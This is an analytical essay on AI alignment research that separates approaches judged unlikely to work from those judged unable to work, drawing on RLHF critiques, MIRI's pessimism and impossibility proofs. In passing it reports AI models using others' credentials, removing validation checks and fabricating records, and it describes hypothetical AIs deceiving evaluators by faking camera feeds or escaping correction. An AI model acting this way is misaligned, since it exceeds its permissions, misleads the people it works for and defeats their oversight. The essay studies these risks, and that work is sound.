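# Judging whether a research approach is unlikely to work or cannot work

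## The difference between unlikely to work and unable to work

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Researchers worry about failures ranging from shoddy conduct to catastrophe. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports audits in which models used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that blocked them, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) considers future systems that knowingly cause severe harm against their developer's intent. Testing alone cannot settle whether a method has worked because, as OpenAI acknowledges, nobody can put a model in every environment it might encounter.

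An approach to alignment is a family of related methods aimed at one problem, including versions nobody has invented yet. The most familiar approach is learning from human feedback, in which people compare several outputs from a model and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it the foundational technique of the current era, in use at all the leading laboratories. The approach depends on people judging outputs accurately, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) warns that once AI systems surpass the people who rate them, training may reward outputs that only look good.

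Two other approaches help the human judge. In iterated amplification, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes as a broad template, a person breaks a hard task into easier pieces for weaker AIs to solve. Developers then train a stronger AI to reproduce the combined result, and repeat the process. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. A different idea is to have the machine infer people's preferences from their behaviour. The best-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) lists among the methods that correct a model through its behaviour. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to find out what the model represents and why it produces its outputs.

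People who work on alignment disagree sharply about which approaches deserve effort. When one of them calls an approach hopeless, they may mean that it will probably fail or that no version of it could succeed. More money and more researchers are a sensible response to the first claim, but they don't address the second.

### The two claims

The non-starter claim is that no version of an approach can meet the success criterion, however much effort people put in within stated limits. Because the claim covers every version, a single one that works refutes it, while failed attempts don't prove it, however many there are. Nobody can assess the claim until the critic has said which methods count as versions of the approach, what result would count as success, and what limits apply to time, money or computing power.

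*You won't solve alignment without agent foundations* contains appropriately scoped questions for reviewing alignment proposals. A reviewer may rate a proposal as promising even if it fails as written, so long as it seems fixable. Otherwise, the reviewer must name its most fatal and unfixable issue. Calling an approach a non-starter means claiming that it has an unfixable issue. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction in its title. A later version of an approach may solve an open problem, but a fundamental limitation affects every version. Even then, the approach is unable to work only if the success criterion requires what the limitation rules out.

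Whether an approach cannot work or is only unlikely to work therefore depends heavily on the criterion. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *My research methodology* (2021), wants training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story ending in "egregious misalignment", his name for an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. He then tells such a story about human feedback. An AI that understands the world better than its evaluators finds a plan for quietly gaining influence and tampering with the cameras they watch through, and the faked pictures please them more than any real outcome would. Christiano concludes from this that human feedback cannot handle the worst plausible situation. But he also says he does not know if or when it would happen. He thinks it is pretty likely eventually but far from certain, and perhaps not for a long time. Plain human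 feedback therefore fails his worst-case standard, but is only doubtful if the standard is working well enough on the next few generations of models.

Shah and colleagues adopt something closer to that more modest standard. They want mitigations for the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and they defer mitigations for anything more powerful. An argument that their methods would fail on an arbitrarily capable AI might therefore be sound without showing that the methods would fail at their stated aim.

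Pessimism is the judgement that an approach will probably not meet its success criterion with the effort and time expected. The probability of success depends on the method and on how many researchers will work on it, how good they are, and how long they have. A single success does not refute the judgement, since improbable things do happen. A pessimist can consistently expect nobody to find a working version while believing that one exists and that someone cleverer or luckier would find it.

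### Splitting the chance of success

It helps to write the chance of success as a product. Let f be the probability that at least one version in the class meets the criterion within the stated limits. Let g(e) be the probability that researchers find such a version and get it working with effort e, given that one exists. If none exists they cannot succeed, so

chance of success = f × g(e).

The class either contains a working version or does not, so f reflects a person's uncertainty about a fixed fact, and 1 − f is their confidence that the non-starter claim is true. Research can change that confidence but not the fact itself. More effort, by contrast, normally raises g(e), but never above 1, so the expected chance of success cannot exceed f at any level of effort.

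Three people who each give an approach a 5% chance of working could have different reasons, such as those in this table.

| f | g(e) | Chance now | Chance with ten times the effort | Chance if a proof showed that a working version exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | about 40% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5% | about 33% | 10% |

The column for extra effort assumes that each further round of work has the same chance of finding the answer, independent of earlier rounds. This overstates the value of extra effort, since researchers tend to try their best ideas early, so the figures are only rough. The last column assumes a proof that gives no hint of where to look.

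Someone with f = 0.05 and g = 1 thinks there is almost certainly nothing to find, and that the work already planned would find it if there were. Adding researchers to this approach would not help. The useful question is whether any version can work, and if a short argument or small experiment could answer it, that should come before the larger work. Someone with f = 1 and g = 0.05 already knows the thing is possible and doubts only that the search will find it. The remedies are more people, better ideas about where to look, and more time (which might mean slowing down the AI systems that create the deadline). Someone with f = 0.5 and g = 0.1 has reason to work on both problems. A proof of possibility would only double the chance of success, and tenfold effort alone could not raise it above one half. The two together would bring it to about 65%.

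Effort can come from AI as well as people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search the literature, propose training methods and test them against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. They also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each on the same benchmarks, and the researchers' methods did worse than the agents' best. This looks like a way to raise g(e) with little human effort, at least for failures that a public benchmark can score. Chen and colleagues contrast these failures with harder tasks, such as supervising a system whose work people cannot reliably judge, where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors through. The result also does not bear on f for those harder problems, because searching faster does not change whether there is a solution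 to find.

Researchers seldom state f and g separately. Christiano comes close. He guesses at a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that looks as if it works, and later defends a "50% probability of possibility". Both numbers may express one rough judgement, since the later one comes in a reply to people who find 50% too optimistic. If the 50% is instead f and the range is the product of f and g, g would be between a half and 1, though he does not do that division himself. Both numbers are also chances of a strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story, which is a weaker standard than working in practice.

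Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is about as pessimistic as anyone in the field, and he places nearly all of the difficulty in g. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), he denies that he is calling anything impossible in principle. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that actually work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to the history of activation functions, the small formulas that set how strongly each unit in a neural network responds. Most networks used to use sigmoids, which are complicated and pass training signals badly through many layers. The field took decades to discover and adopt max(x, 0), which is simpler and works much better.

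With the imaginary textbook, g would be 1 and f would be unchanged. On Yudkowsky's account, people don't have the textbook, and they can't retry because the first serious mistake with a sufficiently dangerous system kills everyone. He also sets a low bar for success, since he would accept a powerful AGI that did one pivotal engineering task with a less than even chance of killing over a billion people. This doesn't imply faith in any particular approach, because a working method of alignment could exist without being a form of human feedback or debate. A person can therefore set f near 1 for alignment as a whole and near 0 for each approach now in use.

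Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gives another reason for a low g. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he says a big part of his pessimism is that almost nobody works on the challenges he considers central. He calls it "flatly false" that the pessimism comes from thinking the problem extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. On his view, e is small for the central challenges, and g(e) might be quite different if effort moved to them.

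### Claims in between

*Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021) observes that people tend to be too eager to classify problems as either "easy" or "impossible". Much serious criticism identifies problems that are neither.

Critics often say that an approach could work, but would take too long or require too many resources. Shah and colleagues allow that some safety approaches might give more robust theoretical guarantees, but find it unclear that these will be ready in time. They consider it plausible that powerful AI arrives by 2030, so they prefer mitigations that developers can easily add to the current training process. Yudkowsky makes a harsher claim of the same type about the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a chat from September 2021, he says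 Olah will get "far too little done far too late", while granting that the work is on a pathway to something important. Both judgements are about g(e) under a deadline. If the deadline were twenty years later, the chance of success would be higher and f would be the same.

Expense and slowness can work differently, because they may be properties of the method rather than of the search for it. Christiano rejects an algorithm if he can tell a story in which it is uncompetitive, or if it might be egregiously misaligned, and he notes how much it matters whether the aligned version costs 1.01 times or 101 times as much as the ordinary one. If every version of an approach must cost a hundred times as much, and the success criterion requires that competing developers be able to afford it, the approach cannot work within those limits. Someone who relaxed the limits would have to withdraw that claim.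 In the 2021 chat, an anonymous participant proposed using AI only to speed up steps that people already know how to check. Yudkowsky replied that a rival with stolen code, doing things the easy way, would get there fifty years of research time sooner. Finding the method earlier would not answer his objection, because the method itself would still be slow.

A critic may also accept that an approach will reach its own goal but deny that this would solve the main problem. Soares (2022) wants more interpretability work, but expects it to be "a force-multiplier that awaits some other plan". For it to solve what he regards as the hard problem, the tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts in an AI whose abilities had suddenly generalised, the AI would need a design that people could aim at a chosen concept, and the tools would have to give people enough understanding to do the aiming.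 He thinks all three are unlikely, but he does not prove that they are impossible. Shah and colleagues could accept much of this, since they list interpretability among the techniques that strengthen other defences. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes a similar criticism of techniques that might work today but "predictably fail to work for superhuman systems". In both cases, the approach may do well on one criterion while the critic cares about another, and the critic will rightly be unimpressed by a success until both sides agree on which criterion matters.

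Someone can also be nearly sure, without proof, that an approach cannot work. Yudkowsky's remarks on scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, seem to be an example. In the same chat he says he has seen no plausible account, for any particular system design, of how thoughts that people can check add up to powerful outputs that people can trust but cannot check. This might justify setting f at 0.02, but not at zero, because the class also contains proposals he has not seen. An f of 0.02 is easy to confuse with a 2% chance of success. The latter is a much weaker claim, compatible with any f from 0.02 upwards, because people may fail at something that can be done.

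### How the claims bear on each other

If the non-starter claim is true, the chance of success is zero at every level of effort within the limits. If someone is confident of the claim but not certain, their confidence sets an upper bound on the chance they should give the approach. For example, a person who is 95% sure that no version can work should give it at most a 5% chance.

Conversely, a low chance of success does not establish the non-starter claim or even make it probable, as the row with f = 1 in the table shows. *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a post that its author no longer endorses, mistakenly infers one from the other. It supposes that AGI is coming soon, that current research is nowhere near a solution, and that this is unlikely to change in time. It then concludes that when AGI first arrives, "it will only be possible to build misaligned AGI". The premises concern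 the progress of research, but the conclusion replaces "unlikely" with "only possible". One could defend the conclusion by reading "possible" as possible with what people will know by then. In that sense, however, an approach becomes possible as soon as somebody works it out, so the conclusion is no longer about what the approach can do.

Refuting a claim that an approach cannot work may barely change its chance of success. If f = 0.95 and g(e) = 0.02, the chance is 1.9%, and a proof that some version works raises f to 1 and the chance to 2%. The proof shows that a critic who said "impossible" was wrong, but gives one who said "it won't happen" almost no reason to reconsider. A working example raises the chance more, because it also shows researchers where to look and so raises g.

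## Working out which claim is being made, and why the two are run together

In November 2021, users of the forum LessWrong argued about whether Yudkowsky thought prosaic alignment was impossible. Prosaic alignment means aligning advanced AI built with roughly today's machine-learning methods. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of his September chat, had just been posted there. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments with what he called a rant about how readily Yudkowsky and MIRI dismissed other people's work. He wrote that nobody except Yudkowsky and some core MIRI staff "actually believes that prosaic alignment is impossible", and that nobody had ever given a good argument for believing it. He later apologised for his tone, which he called needlessly aggressive and uncharitable.

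One commenter replied that Yudkowsky seemed to be saying of prosaic alignment that "it's almost certainly not going to happen because humans are bad at things", not that it is impossible. This is compatible with everyone else's view that it is possible but perhaps very hard. Another commenter agreed, and said they had avoided the word "impossible" earlier in the thread because of its theoretical implications. They distinguished it from "doomed", which for them combined how hard the problem is with how likely people are to solve it before somebody builds AGI. In the notation of the previous section, "doomed" means that f × g(e) is small, while "impossible" means that there is no working version to find.

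The commenters who corrected Shimi seem to have read Yudkowsky correctly, though the transcript itself could support either reading. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky says people are "waiting on a miracle for alignment to be possible at all", even if the leading developer has two years to work, which sounds like a non-starter claim. But he uses "miracle" for any welcome surprise that his model doesn't predict, and elsewhere in the chat he says the work is too hard to finish in the two years or so before a competitor ends the world. In *AGI Ruin*, he adds that human science could overcome all the difficulties he lists with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

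Even so, *AGI Ruin* contains at least one non-starter claim. Some people hope to find a task that an AI could do while still weak enough to be safe, and that would stop every other developer from building a dangerous AGI. Yudkowsky writes that "nothing like that exists". He can be merely pessimistic about alignment as a whole and still think that one approach cannot work, so a reader has to classify each of his claims separately.

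The people in the thread also asked each other for different kinds of evidence. Shimi wanted a very strong case for impossibility before anyone gave up. Ben Pace asked Shimi for a positive case that prosaic work leads to success, and Shimi's gut reaction was that this was the wrong question. Both requests were reasonable, but they suit different claims. Shimi's suits the claim that no version can work, because that claim needs an argument covering every version. If the claim is only that nobody is on course to succeed, it is fair to ask a defender, as Pace did, how the work would lead to success.

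A user called Vaniver gave an example of an argument that applies to every version of an approach. People who wanted to build a bridge to the moon might develop stronger metals and put up taller towers, which would look like progress. But the moon moves relative to the earth, so the bridge could not be a single object, however strong the metal. Vaniver couldn't see how researchers who only try to move forward from where they are would notice a problem like this. The worry is fair, but the analogy doesn't show that prosaic alignment has such a problem. To show that, a critic would have to name the feature of alignment that corresponds to the moon's motion.

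### The objections in Soares's review

Soares thinks he can identify a hard part of the alignment problem, which he calls the sharp left turn. This is a predicted stage at which an AI's abilities generalise widely and its alignment does not. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he goes through about a dozen research plans and asks whether each one deals with it.

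Soares expects many of the AI's new abilities to come from somewhere other than training, by analogy with humans. Much of what modern people can do comes from their culture and textbooks, not their genes. Evolution selected their ancestors for leaving descendants, but once people became generally capable, they invented birth control. An AI might likewise gain abilities through its own thinking and learning, too quickly for its developers to correct its goals by further training. The properties that had made it look aligned would then stop holding. Soares presents this as his own view and says he is not trying to justify it in full.

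His objections to the plans are of several kinds, and they call for different answers.

| Objection | Example of a plan | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The plan assumes the problem away | Training a second system to report what the first one knows | Evidence that abilities will keep coming from training, or a version that works when they don't |
| The plan goes round the problem | Eric Drexler's proposal to use many narrow AI services in place of one general system | Evidence that narrow services can do enough, soon enough, to make the general system unnecessary |
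| The plan addresses the problem but will probably fail | John Wentworth's search for a common format that concepts share across different minds | Progress on the central hypothesis |
| The plan solves the problem only if it succeeds wildly | Interpretability | Results that approach the ambitious goal |

Eliciting latent knowledge is the plan to train a second system in the hope that it will warn people as soon as the first starts to consider deception. Soares replies that this assumes most of the first system's abilities come from "the slow grind of gradient descent", the process that gradually adjusts a network during training. If the abilities come suddenly from elsewhere, the second system may no longer understand the first. If it does keep up, it must be very capable itself, and people then have to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn.

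This is close to a non-starter claim, but it is conditional on the sharp left turn. Richard Ngo, one of the researchers Soares discusses, put his credence in Soares's view of the turn at perhaps 20%. Even if Ngo accepted that a certain plan is sure to fail if Soares is right, he could still give it up to an 80% chance of success. Rohin Shah, another of them, agreed that his own plans don't engage much with the scenario, and explained that he doesn't expect it to happen. Christiano replied that he did not yet see the turn as a bottleneck. None of them needs to find a flaw in the reasoning about what happens after the turn to think that a plan could work.

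Soares's objection to Drexler is a dilemma. Either the narrow services fail to capture the heart of intelligence and don't matter, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring the whole alignment problem back. If both halves were certain, no version of the plan could work. But Soares introduces the dilemma with "mostly I expect", so he is forecasting that the plan will fail, even though his argument is structured like one that shows it cannot work.

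Soares is much more positive about Wentworth's plan. If different minds share a format for concepts because of objective facts about the world, people might be able to identify the concepts in an AI's mind even after its way of thinking has changed. Soares thinks success here would solve a big part of the problem, but he doesn't believe the key hypothesis or expect the research to succeed. He says, though, that if he were making the same complaint about a hundred fairly uncorrelated research programmes, he would start to think the odds were good. If each had an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 87%, whereas if none of them could work, it would be zero. His remark therefore only makes sense if he thinks such plans have a small but real chance of working.

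His three conditions for interpretability are tools that keep working, an AI that people can aim, and enough understanding to aim it. He gives no probabilities. If each condition had a one-in-five chance given the ones before it, all three would hold with a chance of 0.8%, which is unlikely but not impossible. Interpretability researchers can work on better tools, but whether the AI's design lets people aim it depends mostly on the people who build it. A critic who thinks the design is the main obstacle should therefore want to change how developers build AI, and has no particular reason to give up on interpretability.

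Soares also says that interpretability researchers are aiming at much more achievable targets, and that their progress is consistent with never reaching the ambitious ones. He is complaining about where the effort goes. He says he would count a serious attempt at the ambitious version as a real effort by humanity to solve its central technical challenge, even though he doesn't have much hope in that particular programme.

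Most of the review consists of dialogues between Soares and imagined versions of other researchers. He warns that he is probably misunderstanding some of the proposals and making others sound stupider than they are. Only the section on Stuart Armstrong uses real quotations, and Soares didn't get feedback from most of the people he portrays because asking for it had been slow. One commenter said they would be embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases, since quoting the published text at least shows readers that the position being criticized is real. Another praised Soares for engaging seriously with so many people's research, which they thought was rare in the field.

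The complaint about paraphrase is partly justified, because a paraphrase can change which claim is under discussion. The imagined Ngo ends a speech by saying that he doesn't see why Soares is worried. The real Ngo replied that he shared Soares's worry, for the same reasons, but didn't see why Soares was so confident. He already agrees with the argument that alignment might fail, so that argument addresses only the imagined Ngo's objection.

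### What Casper and colleagues mean by "fundamental"

Researchers can also draw the distinction for each problem with an approach, rather than for the approach as a whole, as Casper and colleagues did in their 2023 survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). By their definition, RLHF has three parts: people evaluate an AI's outputs, a second model learns to imitate those evaluations, and the AI then trains to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. They call a problem tractable if better methodology could reasonably address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF.

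Casper and colleagues' tractable problems include careless evaluators and evaluators who can't see enough. In one experiment, people watched flat images of a simulated robotic hand and rated its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because the evaluators couldn't tell this from reaching for it. Casper and colleagues presumably call this tractable because extra camera angles or other information would help.

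Casper and colleagues count the difficulty of judging hard tasks among RLHF's fundamental problems. They cite a 2022 study in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries of passages still missed over half of the critical errors. Today's models are far more capable, so unaided evaluators now face harder judgements. Another fundamental problem they list is that people can be misled, since RLHF rewards what evaluators approve of, which isn't always what is good.

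Casper and colleagues use "fundamental" in a weaker sense than the word suggests. Better use of RLHF can make many of the problems they call fundamental less severe, and they recommend avoiding these problems by not using RLHF or compensating for them with other safety measures. They don't use "tractable" to mean fully solvable either. They call careless mistakes tractable while admitting that nobody can eliminate them entirely, and they describe the distinction between the two categories as soft. They also list the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental. Every developer with a finite budget faces this trade-off, and many have still trained useful models, so it doesn't rule out using RLHF for that purpose.

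Whether a problem counts as "fundamental" also depends on which methods count as RLHF. Suppose an AI assistant points out errors to the people who evaluate another model. People still give feedback, a reward model still learns to imitate it, and the evaluated model is still trained against the reward model, so the method seems to fit the three-part definition. If the assistant enabled people to judge hard tasks reliably, it would solve a "fundamental" problem within RLHF. Someone could reply that this is no longer purely human feedback. The problem could then still be called fundamental, but the claim would apply to fewer methods than it seemed to.

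The 2023 survey lists sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, under both labels. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers later made progress on the kind of sycophancy that a benchmark can score, but not on the fundamental problem of outputs that people cannot reliably judge.

### What counts as "current techniques"

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, led to a dispute about the boundaries of a much larger class of approaches. Its thesis is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, whose title abbreviates the book's, offers a counterexample. Its author, who works at the European AI Office but writes in a personal capacity, calls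 the argument somewhat pedantic but important.

The argument starts with the author's friends, who are clever, kind and good at working in large teams. If someone could run billions of emulations of their brains at a hundred times normal speed, the author thinks the resulting collective would soon surpass humanity in science, economics and war, and would probably not kill everyone. Because brain emulation is nothing like current AI techniques, the author then replaces the emulations with AI systems of about the same ability and benevolence. The author thinks developers could probably produce these with current methods and a good deal of trial and error. A collective of billions of them would meet the book's definition of a superintelligence, because it would be much more capable than any human at almost every kind of task.

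The collective could guard against drifting from its original values. Each copy might run for a limited time, with newer copies watching older ones, and different copies might filter their inputs differently so that a single malicious message could not corrupt them all. The author concludes that a superintelligence built this way is not overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. The book's thesis doesn't give a probability, but the author takes it to imply more than 90%.

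Commenters attacked several parts of the argument. One pointed out that the book has a chapter on why training does not give developers the AI they wanted. Another asked whether "normal conditions", under which the AIs are supposed to be as nice as the author's friends, could include running as a giant collective in which each copy meets people a thousand times less often. That commenter agreed that something like the plan could work in principle, and that the necessary changes to training might not be very complicated. But they said that most things aren't complicated once people know them, and that figuring them out still takes a lot of work.

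A different commenter objected to reading the book's thesis literally. Ordinary conditional statements leave out possibilities that nobody expects, and this commenter thought the thesis did too. For example, if someone says that over a billion people will die if a major nuclear power launches most of its weapons, it would be pedantic to reply that the country could fire them all into the ocean.

The strength of the counterexample depends on which superintelligences the thesis covers. If it covers every superintelligence that anyone could build with similar techniques, one safe design would refute it, even if nobody would ever choose that design. The AI collective has been described but not built, so it weakens the thesis to the extent that its steps are plausible. If the thesis covers only what developers are likely to build under present incentives, the collective is irrelevant. Its author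 concedes this, expecting developers to go on to build faster and more unified minds. One commenter took "current techniques" to include the safety plans that AI companies now say they will follow, and on that reading too the collective may be too different to count as a counterexample.

The phrase about "the present understanding of AI" makes the thesis harder to interpret. If researchers discovered how to align today's kind of neural network, the thesis would not apply to them, because their understanding would be different even though their techniques were similar. So the book can be read as very confident that current methods would fail given today's understanding, without denying that better-informed people could use related methods safely. The counterexample's author complains that it is unclear which version of the thesis Yudkowsky and Soares endorse, and thinks this is a major reason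 discussion of the book has been unproductive.

*The statement "IABIED" is true* makes a related complaint that the book's critics run together whether its arguments are sound, whether its title is true, and whether governments should adopt its policy of shutting down AI development. The title could be true even if the arguments for it are bad. Someone could also reject the title as too strong but still support the shutdown because they think superintelligence has a 30% chance of killing everyone.

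### Why people mix up the claims

These cases come from a small community that argues in public. They suggest how people come to confuse the two claims, but they don't measure how often it happens.

People confuse the two claims partly because "doomed", "hopeless" and "won't work" can all describe either an approach with no working version or one that people will probably not get working. Listeners then assume the meaning they expect. Shimi argued against "impossible" in a thread where another commenter had avoided the word on purpose.

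Speakers also leave out deadlines they take for granted. Soares guesses that at the last decade's rate of progress, some of the theoretical research he likes would take a century to produce enough understanding to align an AI. This is good news to someone who expects to have two hundred years, but to someone who expects AGI within ten, it makes the research useless unless it speeds up. In *On AGI Ruin*, a commentary on Yudkowsky's list, thezvi describes how the argument moves from one claim towards the other. If people must solve alignment on the first try and also quickly, a "highly difficult but potentially solvable problem" becomes "all but impossible". Thezvi finds this plausible but is not confident in it. A reader who remembers the conclusion but forgets the conditions will remember a non-starter claim.

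A critic may silently hold things other than a deadline fixed. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky blamed technical difficulties for his grim outlook. An anonymous participant answered that this sounded like a coordination problem, since humanity could in principle agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that the problem was technical relative to any remotely plausible level of coordination. They hardly disagreed about the facts, but Yudkowsky treated the behaviour of governments and companies as a limit within which alignment researchers must work, while the participant treated it as something that might change.

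Other disagreements that look like disputes over methods are about how hard the problem is. Shimi had compared MIRI to founders of cancer research who decide that biological experiments could never cure cancer. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky is more like someone who is worried about ageing and keeps being offered radiotherapy. However well radiotherapy treats cancer, its successes won't persuade him that it can cure ageing. The commenter suggested measuring this sort of disagreement by asking people how much existential risk from AI there would be if nobody did any more research aimed at aligning AGI. Two people who gave very different answers would probably disagree about almost any method, even if they agreed on what it could do.

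People tend to leave out small chances in conversation. The book's thesis is that everyone will die, which a reader might take to mean a probability of over 90%. The difference between a 2% chance and none is too small to matter for many decisions, but it matters a great deal when someone adds up many approaches, as in Soares's remark about a hundred research programmes, or when failure would be so bad that even a 2% chance of avoiding it is valuable.

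People can also mistake the lack of a known plan for proof that no plan is possible. Yudkowsky comes close to this when he writes that nobody has named an AI task that is both weak enough to be safe and powerful enough to stop other developers because no such task exists. His claim that the approach is a non-starter rests on a separate argument, that preventing every other AGI project takes great power and nothing that powerful is safe through weakness alone. The failure to name an example is some further evidence, since people have looked, but its strength depends on how many have looked and how well they would recognise an answer.

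Slow progress raises the same question. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* doubts that MIRI's way of thinking gives a useful view of progress or of the insights still missing. It compares the book's position to an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson, who asked AI researchers how far their field had come in twenty years. They said about 5–10% of the way, and he inferred that at least a century remained. AI has since advanced much faster than that. The comparison shows that even people who know a field well can misjudge how far they are from a goal when they don't know what reaching it will involve, though it doesn't show that alignment research will speed up too.

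Finally, both camps have reasons to keep their usual tone. *Book Review*, an essay about the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that each side sincerely believes its position and also thinks its message is better public relations. The more moderate side thinks that caution keeps academia, industry and government willing to talk. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing and might respond to a clear and alarming case. A critic who wants to raise the alarm therefore has some incentive to say "can't" when they mean "almost certainly won't". A researcher who needs collaborators has some incentive to call an approach difficult while privately thinking it cannot work. These incentives are not evidence of bad faith in a particular case, or of which side is right.

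### Restating the claim

Much of this confusion would go away if critics said which versions of the approach they mean, what would count as success, how capable the AI is, how much effort researchers will make and how long they have. Critics should also say what would change their minds. "Interpretability won't work" specifies none of this. The table gives two sets of answers, using an ambitious criterion for success based on Soares's review. He says building an AGI that predictably makes as much diamond as possible, even after its abilities generalise, would be an enormous advance because it would show that people can aim such a system at something they choose.

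| | As pessimism | As a non-starter claim |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The tools that researchers are developing now, and their likely successors | Every possible method of reading a model's internal computations |
| Success criterion | People can use the tools to aim the AI at a chosen goal, such as making diamond, and it keeps that goal | The same |
| Capability of the AI | Its abilities have generalised far beyond its training | The same |
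| Effort | About as many researchers as now, with similar aims | Any number of researchers, with whatever aims would help most |
| Deadline | Before anyone builds such an AI | None for inventing the method, but it must work before the AI can escape correction |
| What would change the critic's mind | Tools that keep working as models gain new abilities, or many more people aiming at this criterion | One method that works, or a mistake in the argument that rules them all out |

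Soares's review supports only the pessimistic claim, since he leaves open that all three of his conditions could hold. To defend the non-starter claim, someone would have to argue that no tool could ever give people the required understanding, or that no AI with such general abilities could have a design that people can aim. Pointing out that today's tools fall short would not be enough.

Changing the success criterion also changes the claim. Suppose success means that interpretability tools help developers catch some cases of deception in the next few generations of models. Soares might well expect interpretability research to succeed by that standard, since he says better tools improve humanity's position even if they never meet his three conditions.

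If a critic can't fill in the whole table, one can often tell which claim they are making by asking for their probability of success with present effort, then with ten times the effort, then with an extra twenty years. A pessimist's answers should rise, while someone making the non-starter claim should give roughly the same low number each time. The questions need to specify that the extra effort goes where the critic thinks it should. Otherwise Soares, who thinks most researchers neglect the central problems, could seem to think alignment is impossible.

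The hardest question for a critic to answer usefully is often what would change their mind. Some of Soares's opponents say that if he is right they will find out in time, because it will turn out to be mysteriously difficult to train language models to answer ethical questions. He replies that his model doesn't predict this, and that he doesn't expect much more advance evidence than people already have. Good behaviour in today's models can't do much to change his mind, since he expects it before the turn. He says he would update if someone showed him a training method that surprised him, and he offers to go through a list of proposed methods and explain why each would fail. Anyone who wants to test his pessimism has to do so mainly by examining those explanations, because on his account the decisive experiment would come too late to be useful.

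## Proving that an approach cannot work

The best support for a claim that an approach cannot work is an impossibility result, which is a proof that nothing in a defined class can have a defined property, given stated premises. Such a proof applies even to methods in the class that nobody has invented yet. But people often repeat the conclusion without the definitions and premises, and it then seems to rule out far more than it does.

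Even if the mathematics is correct, the conclusion depends on whether the proof covers every version of the approach that people would try, whether its premises hold in practice, and whether the approach could succeed without the property that the proof rules out. An unrealistic premise is a concern if it makes the task harder than it really is, but not if it makes the task easier. A method that provably fails with perfect data and unlimited computing power will also fail with less.

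A simple example of the first check comes from *Perceptrons* (1969), in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on neural networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold t. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. Then both weights, w₁ and w₂, must exceed t. When both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so t ≥ 0. When both inputs are 1, the total is w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, so the perceptron wrongly answers yes. No training method can fix this, because no suitable weights exist.

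A second layer removes the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another that both are, and a third can answer yes when the first fires and the second doesn't. Minsky and Papert knew that their theorems did not cover networks with many layers, but they doubted that anyone would find a comparably useful way to train them. They reported an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. In the notation used earlier, they had shown that f = 0 for certain tasks with one layer, and they guessed that g was low for many layers. The guess was wrong. Researchers popularised a practical training method for many-layered networks in the 1980s, and such networks now underlie the leading AI systems. Historians disagree about how far the book caused the decline of neural-network research in the 1970s, but anyone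 who cited it as proof that many-layered networks could not work was relying on the guess.

### Inferring what a person wants from what they do

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a machine cannot learn people's preferences from their behaviour alone, however much of it the machine sees. Favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

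An explanation of a person's behaviour has two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, scores every action in every situation according to what the person wants. The planner, p, turns those wants into actions, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The policy, π, is what the person would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π. The machine observes π and has to infer R from it.

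Suppose a host offers Ana a slice of cake and she declines. The table gives five ways to split her behaviour into a planner and a reward.

| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Cake, but she wants to lose weight more | She weighs the two fairly well |
| Cake | She is too shy to accept it |
| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed routine, which includes declining cake |
| To do exactly what she does, whatever that is | She always picks the best action |
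| To do anything except what she does | She always picks the worst action |

All five explanations predict that Ana will decline. The first two are the sort a friend might give. Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three degenerate, because they fit any behaviour and reveal nothing useful about the person.

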